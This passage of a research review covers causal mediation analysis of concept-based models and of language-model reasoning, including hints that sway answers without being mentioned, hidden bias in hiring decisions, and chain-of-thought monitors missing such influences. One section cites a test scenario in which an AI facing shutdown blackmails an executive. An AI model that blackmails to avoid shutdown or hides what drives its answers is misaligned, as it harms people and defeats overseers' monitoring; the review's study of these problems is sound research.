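Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, pass on corrections in another way. After a correction, they combine two probability distributions over the concepts. One comes from a neural network, which uses the picture but doesn't update the other concepts. The other comes from a probabilistic circuit, a structure for exact calculation built from the causal graph, which updates the other concepts but ignores the picture. The combined distribution is proportional to

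P(network)^(1−α) × P(circuit)^α

In one test, the network adds two handwritten digits. In the data, the second digit is one more than the first in 80 per cent of cases, and each of the other nine digits has a probability of 2.2 per cent. Suppose a user corrects the first digit to 3, while the network gives the second a 60 per cent probability of being 7 and a 10 per cent probability of being 4. With α = 0.9, the combined distribution favours 4 over 7 by about 21 to 1. With α = 0.3, it slightly favours 7.

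All the models Chen and Zhao compared performed similarly on ordinary test data. The differences became large when they turned the pictures upside down, which reduced the network's accuracy on individual digits from over 92 per cent to below 20. After one correction, their model beat the next best by 23 points on the sums, and after two corrections it led by 24 points on photographs of faces. They used α = 0.9 for these tests, but α = 0.3 worked best on ordinary pictures, where the network was reliable.

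The upside-down test favours a method that relies on the graph, because rotating a picture doesn't change how the digits relate to each other. If new data no longer followed the 80 per cent rule, the circuit would spread the error. The method also assumes that the graph is correct, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the concepts contain everything needed for the label.

Both graph-based methods treat a correction as an intervention, which is questionable. A doctor who tells the model that a patient has bronchitis is reporting an observation, not causing the disease, and that observation should also raise the model's smoking score. An intervention changes only the concepts downstream of it, so the smoking score stays the same. The experiments largely avoid this problem by correcting concepts from the top of the graph down, but a doctor who noticed the bronchitis first would get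 less benefit.

### When a correction makes the prediction worse

Even accurate corrections can do harm if the user makes only some of them. Suppose a label score is 2 × c₁ − 2 × c₂, and both concepts are present but the model has predicted 0 for each. The score is still correct, at 0, because the errors cancel. Correcting only the first concept changes the score to 2, and correcting the second brings it back to 0.

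Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied this problem in models that combine named concepts with an unlabelled side channel. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction

Earlier work proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless. The side channel must contain everything about the label that the named concepts miss, and each concept's information must stay in that concept's score. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. The label predictor may have learned to combine a wrong concept score with the side channel, and that combination stops working when only the score is corrected.

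They then trained models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Correction tended to do more harm when the concept set left out more of the information needed to name the species. Training the models to do well with every concept corrected made full correction slightly beneficial on average, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the corrections were still harmful at some point. Adding a penalty for any correction that increased the loss reduced this to 51.4 per cent. Species accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent throughout.

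The 91.2 per cent overstates the harm because it counts even a tiny increase in average loss as harmful. The largest increase along the sampled orders averaged 0.0054, and the penalty cut it to 0.0004. In a similar set-up, *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.74 before any correction.

Lai and colleagues also question whether less harm means better corrections. They separate the increases in loss that corrections cause from the decreases:

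loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Suppose a model starts with a loss of 1.00, and its corrections add 0.10 to the loss (harm) and remove 0.30 (gain), for a final loss of 0.80. A model that responds half as strongly has only 0.05 of harm but also only 0.15 of gain, so it ends at 0.90. Harm can also fall because the model starts from worse predictions, which corrections have less room to make worse.

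A repeat of the bird experiment showed both effects. The penalty reduced harm along the correction paths in all 80 concept sets, but it also raised the loss in all 80, and almost all of that increase was present before any correction. With the starting predictions held fixed, the penalised model kept 8.5 per cent of the harm from a first correction and 9.3 per cent of the useful gain. Shrinking the unpenalised model's response to corrections, typically to about an eighth of its size, gave the same largest average harm as the penalty at a lower loss.

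They found a similar trade-off in breast ultrasound, where radiologists describe features such as a lesion's shape and margin. They compared training on the average loss over possible corrections with training on the worst-case loss. Starting from the same predictions, worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced useful gain by more each time. On one dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and gain by 0.073. The comparisons are not independent because they share data and models, and the models predicted the concepts poorly. A separate test on 146 reserved cases showed the same trade-off but was inconclusive.

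## Hints to a language model: influence through and around the written reasoning

A concept bottleneck model can use a picture only through its concept scores. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers has no such restriction, because it can still read the question when it picks the answer. Something in the question can therefore influence the answer through the written reasoning or directly.

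Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and look for cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer. Other hints are claims that the model gave this answer before, or that an automatic grader will mark it correct, as in *Lie to Me* (2026). The model's reasoning often doesn't mention the hint, and many studies call such reasoning unfaithful.

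Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this conclusion doesn't follow. Their causal graph has two routes:

- hint → reasoning → answer
- hint → answer

The written reasoning is the mediator. A hint that mentions a professor can change the reasoning, and through it the answer, even if the word "professor" never appears in the reasoning.

### One question, four combinations

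One of the test questions is whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that the coin would meet too much resistance and probably sink, and it answered no. After a hint that a professor favored "yes", it wrote that the flowing mercury would pull the coin along. It didn't mention the professor or the real reason, which is that most coins float on mercury because mercury is denser than they are.

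Zaman and Srivastava combine prompts and reasoning from the two runs and record the probability of the hinted answer. With invented probabilities for "yes", the four combinations could be:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **No hint in the prompt** | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **Hint in the prompt** | 0.30 | 0.90 |

- Direct effect (add the hint, keep the old reasoning): 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20
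- Indirect effect (leave out the hint, swap in the new reasoning): 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50
- Total effect (change both): 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

These are the natural effects from the background section. They add up to 0.70, and the other 0.10 arises only when the hint and the new reasoning occur together. Most of the hint's influence in this example passes through reasoning that never mentions it.

### Results for five models

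The main experiments used three small models on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions (ARC-Easy, OpenbookQA and StrategyQA). Besides the professor, there was a "metadata" hint, which gave the answer in a computer-readable tag, and a "black squares" hint, which marked the suggested option with the same symbol that had marked the right answers in earlier examples. The suggested answer was always one the model had not chosen by itself. On the 2,376 ARC-Easy questions, the models switched to it as follows:

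| Model | Professor: switched | Hint not acknowledged | Metadata: switched | Hint not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,427 | 1,181 | 2,282 | 2,272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 161 | 158 | 160 | 160 |
| Llama-3-8B | 345 | 318 | 1,125 | 1,123 |

Another language model classified whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, but in a sample of 100 cases it detected only 31 per cent of the acknowledgements that people identified.

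With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three models on all three question sets. In the four pairings of model and question set that stood out, the direct effect was larger for Gemma on ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The metadata hint acted mostly directly, and the black squares acted mostly through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that little reasoning is needed when a tag contains the answer.

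When parts of the study were repeated with two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B again showed indirect effects. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, which means the reasoning it wrote after seeing the tag made the tagged answer less likely once the tag was removed.

These results refute the idea that reasoning which omits a hint can't carry the hint's influence. They are weaker evidence against the model picking the hinted answer first and then justifying it. A justification written afterwards can still lead the model to the hinted answer when someone moves it to a prompt without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava's printed examples also end by stating the answer. If the swapped-in text includes that last line, just copying it can raise the indirect effect.

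Their argument that the reasoning is merely incomplete has a similar weakness. They sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses acknowledged the hint. For Gemma and the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 with 16 responses. But a 13 per cent chance of acknowledgement in each independent response would be enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89), and at that rate a reader who sees one response would usually learn nothing about the professor.

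### Why the effects are not shares

The hint's influence cannot be split into shares, such as 60 per cent through the reasoning, when either route is enough by itself. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.05 with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 0.85 with either one, and 0.95 with both. The direct and indirect effects are then 0.80 each, although the total effect is 0.90.

Something like this may have happened with Gemma on StrategyQA, where the indirect effect was significant. In a separate test in the same setting, Zaman and Srivastava left the professor hint in the prompt and replaced the reasoning with three dots. None of the 83 answers changed, which suggests that the answers didn't need the reasoning when the hint was present. The two results are compatible because the indirect effect measures what the reasoning does when the hint is absent.

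### Following the influence through the text

Cutting the reasoning short avoids the problem of the copied last line. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 questions on which a hint attributed to a professor made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved its first sentence to a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

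The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible for the change. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in reasoning written with a hint.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used the same method on 40 pieces of medical reasoning that followed a misleading cue without mentioning it. When the cue was false clinical evidence, the wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50 per cent about a third of the way through the reasoning. When the cue just asserted an answer, it reached that point almost three quarters of the way through.

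Both studies selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, so the probability of that answer was bound to be high by the end. The model also reaches wrong answers without hints, and their probability would rise during the reasoning too. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that, without a comparison to runs without hints, they can't tell how much of the late rise would occur whenever the model settles on an answer.

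### Mediators inside the network

The mediator can also be an internal part of the model, such as a neuron. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of analysis for language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability 0.14 times that of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find the indirect effect through a neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it would have had for "man". In the small version of GPT-2, changing 4 per cent of the neurons matched the effect of changing them all. In a related test with pronouns, 10 of the 144 attention heads (components that draw information from earlier words) were enough to match the full effect. The neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all were changed at once, so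 testing neurons one by one would miss most of their combined effect.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) finds a mediator for a step that the model never writes down. Gemma-2-27B had to infer from examples that it should name the capital of a given city's country. The experimenters also ran a second prompt, which asked for a telephone code and was about a university in another country. They copied the values of two attention heads from the second prompt into the first. The capital of the second country then entered the model's top ten answers at least 73 per cent of the time and came first more than 40 per cent of the time. It had typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands before the change. Neither prompt had asked for that capital, so the two heads seem to encode the country itself.

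### Sequences of actions

An AI agent searches, reads, calls tools and then decides. Each action can affect the decision directly or by changing what the agent does next. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) separates these two effects by resampling one action from a recorded run while keeping all later actions as recorded.

Mahale's example is a small artificial system. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a later tool call copies that value 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is

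outcome = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call

In the recorded run, the retrieval was 1 and the tool call copied it, so the outcome was 1. A redrawn retrieval is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

- **Total effect.** If the tool call responds as it did in the recorded run, a retrieval of 0 gives an outcome of 0. The average outcome is 0.50, so the effect is −0.50.
- **Direct effect.** If the tool call stays at 1, a retrieval of 0 gives an outcome of 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the effect is −0.25.
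- **Mediated effect.** The difference between the two is −0.25, so half of the retrieval's effect passes through the tool call.

The total effect is informative only if the later steps reuse the random draws of the recorded run. With fresh draws, redrawing an irrelevant step at the start of the run also redraws the retrieval, so the irrelevant step gets the same total effect of −0.50. Reusing the draws is hard in practice. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different texts.

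A step can influence the outcome even when its total effect is zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval, so one of them is 1, the other is 0, and the outcome is 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval can only swap the two values, which leaves the outcome at 0.5. The total effect is therefore zero, although the direct effect is still 0.25 in size.

The mediated share can also exceed 100 per cent. If the outcome is 0.2 × retrieval − 0.8 × tool call, the total effect is +0.30 and the direct effect is −0.10. The mediated effect is +0.40, about 133 per cent of the total. Mahale therefore leaves the share undefined when the direct and total effects have opposite signs. All these figures come from artificial systems. Mahale has published a plan for a test on a real agent but has not run the test.

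### Text the model would not have written

Fixing the tool call at 1 after the retrieval has changed to 0 creates a sequence that Mahale's system would produce only one time in ten. Natural effects in medicine have a related problem, and *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) explains that they need their own assumptions about which combinations can occur. Researchers can try every combination on a language model, but its reaction to an unusual one may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

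Macar and colleagues measured how much this matters in a scenario where an AI system facing shutdown could blackmail an executive. They inserted sentences into its reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or contexts, hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences of similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail altogether.

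The size of the effect also depends on the inserted text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) began the model's reasoning with an explicit decision to leave out an obvious item, such as Einstein in a list of great scientists. The share of answers that included the item fell from over 99 per cent to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model and the reason given. The inserted text was artificial, but it was an instruction and came before any of the model's own reasoning.

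In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues edited intermediate results that should fully determine a model's answer, such as the checklist from which it calculates a student's grade. They measured how often the answer matched the intermediate result before the edit, and how often it matched both before and after. On three of four tasks, the second figure was 18 to 23 percentage points lower. When predicting the output of short programs, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own step-by-step trace in 74 per cent of cases, but matched both that trace and an edited one in only 16 per cent.

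That drop doesn't prove that the original trace was unimportant, because the program was still in the prompt and the model could work out the right output while ignoring a deliberately wrong trace. The same can happen with a hint. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a model with a metadata hint argued that electricity needs an unobstructed path, so a computer's circuit must be "open". Given the same reasoning without the hint, the model might notice the mistake, which would make the indirect effect look smaller than the reasoning's influence in the original run.

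### What a reader can learn from the reasoning

Even a large indirect effect doesn't mean that a reader could tell what caused the answer. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates with identical résumés but different names. Sentences that raised the chance of an interview were somewhat more common for Black women than for white men. In a regression, the presence or absence of certain kinds of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the effect of ethnicity and gender. This estimate is correlational, and because it is a share, it has the weaknesses described above. Each sentence was about the candidate's experience or skills, so someone reading one decision would see ordinary reasons and would have to compare many decisions to see the bias.

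*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning becomes more revealing when the model can't answer without it. It uses hard diagnoses that the model got right less than 1 per cent of the time without reasoning, so the model could not have settled on the answer before it began to write. The paper then compares the model's success with and without a fact such as the patient's sex. If the model is right 50 per cent of the time with the fact and 40 per cent without it, at least (50 − 40) / 50 = 20 per cent of the correct answers it gives with the fact depend on that fact.

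By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent. These influences almost never appeared in the written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model may need written steps for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, and account for age or sex separately at the end. The written reasoning is then necessary for the answer, but age or sex affects the answer without going through it.

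Asking the model afterwards is an unreliable substitute. When Hao and colleagues asked models why Einstein was missing, the answers often gave an invented reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. The answers mentioned the inserted reason in only 1 to 18 per cent of cases when it was hatred of humans, and in 14 to 71 per cent when it was more respectable.

The written reasoning is still better evidence of a cue's influence than the final response. In the medical study by Linzmayer and Elhadad, the reasoning mentioned the misleading cue in 81 to 98 per cent of cases, so the examples they analysed in which it did not were a minority. A second language model, told what to look for, detected 78 per cent of the corrupted decisions from one model's reasoning and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other cases. From the final responses alone, it never detected more than 32 per cent of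 the corrupted decisions.
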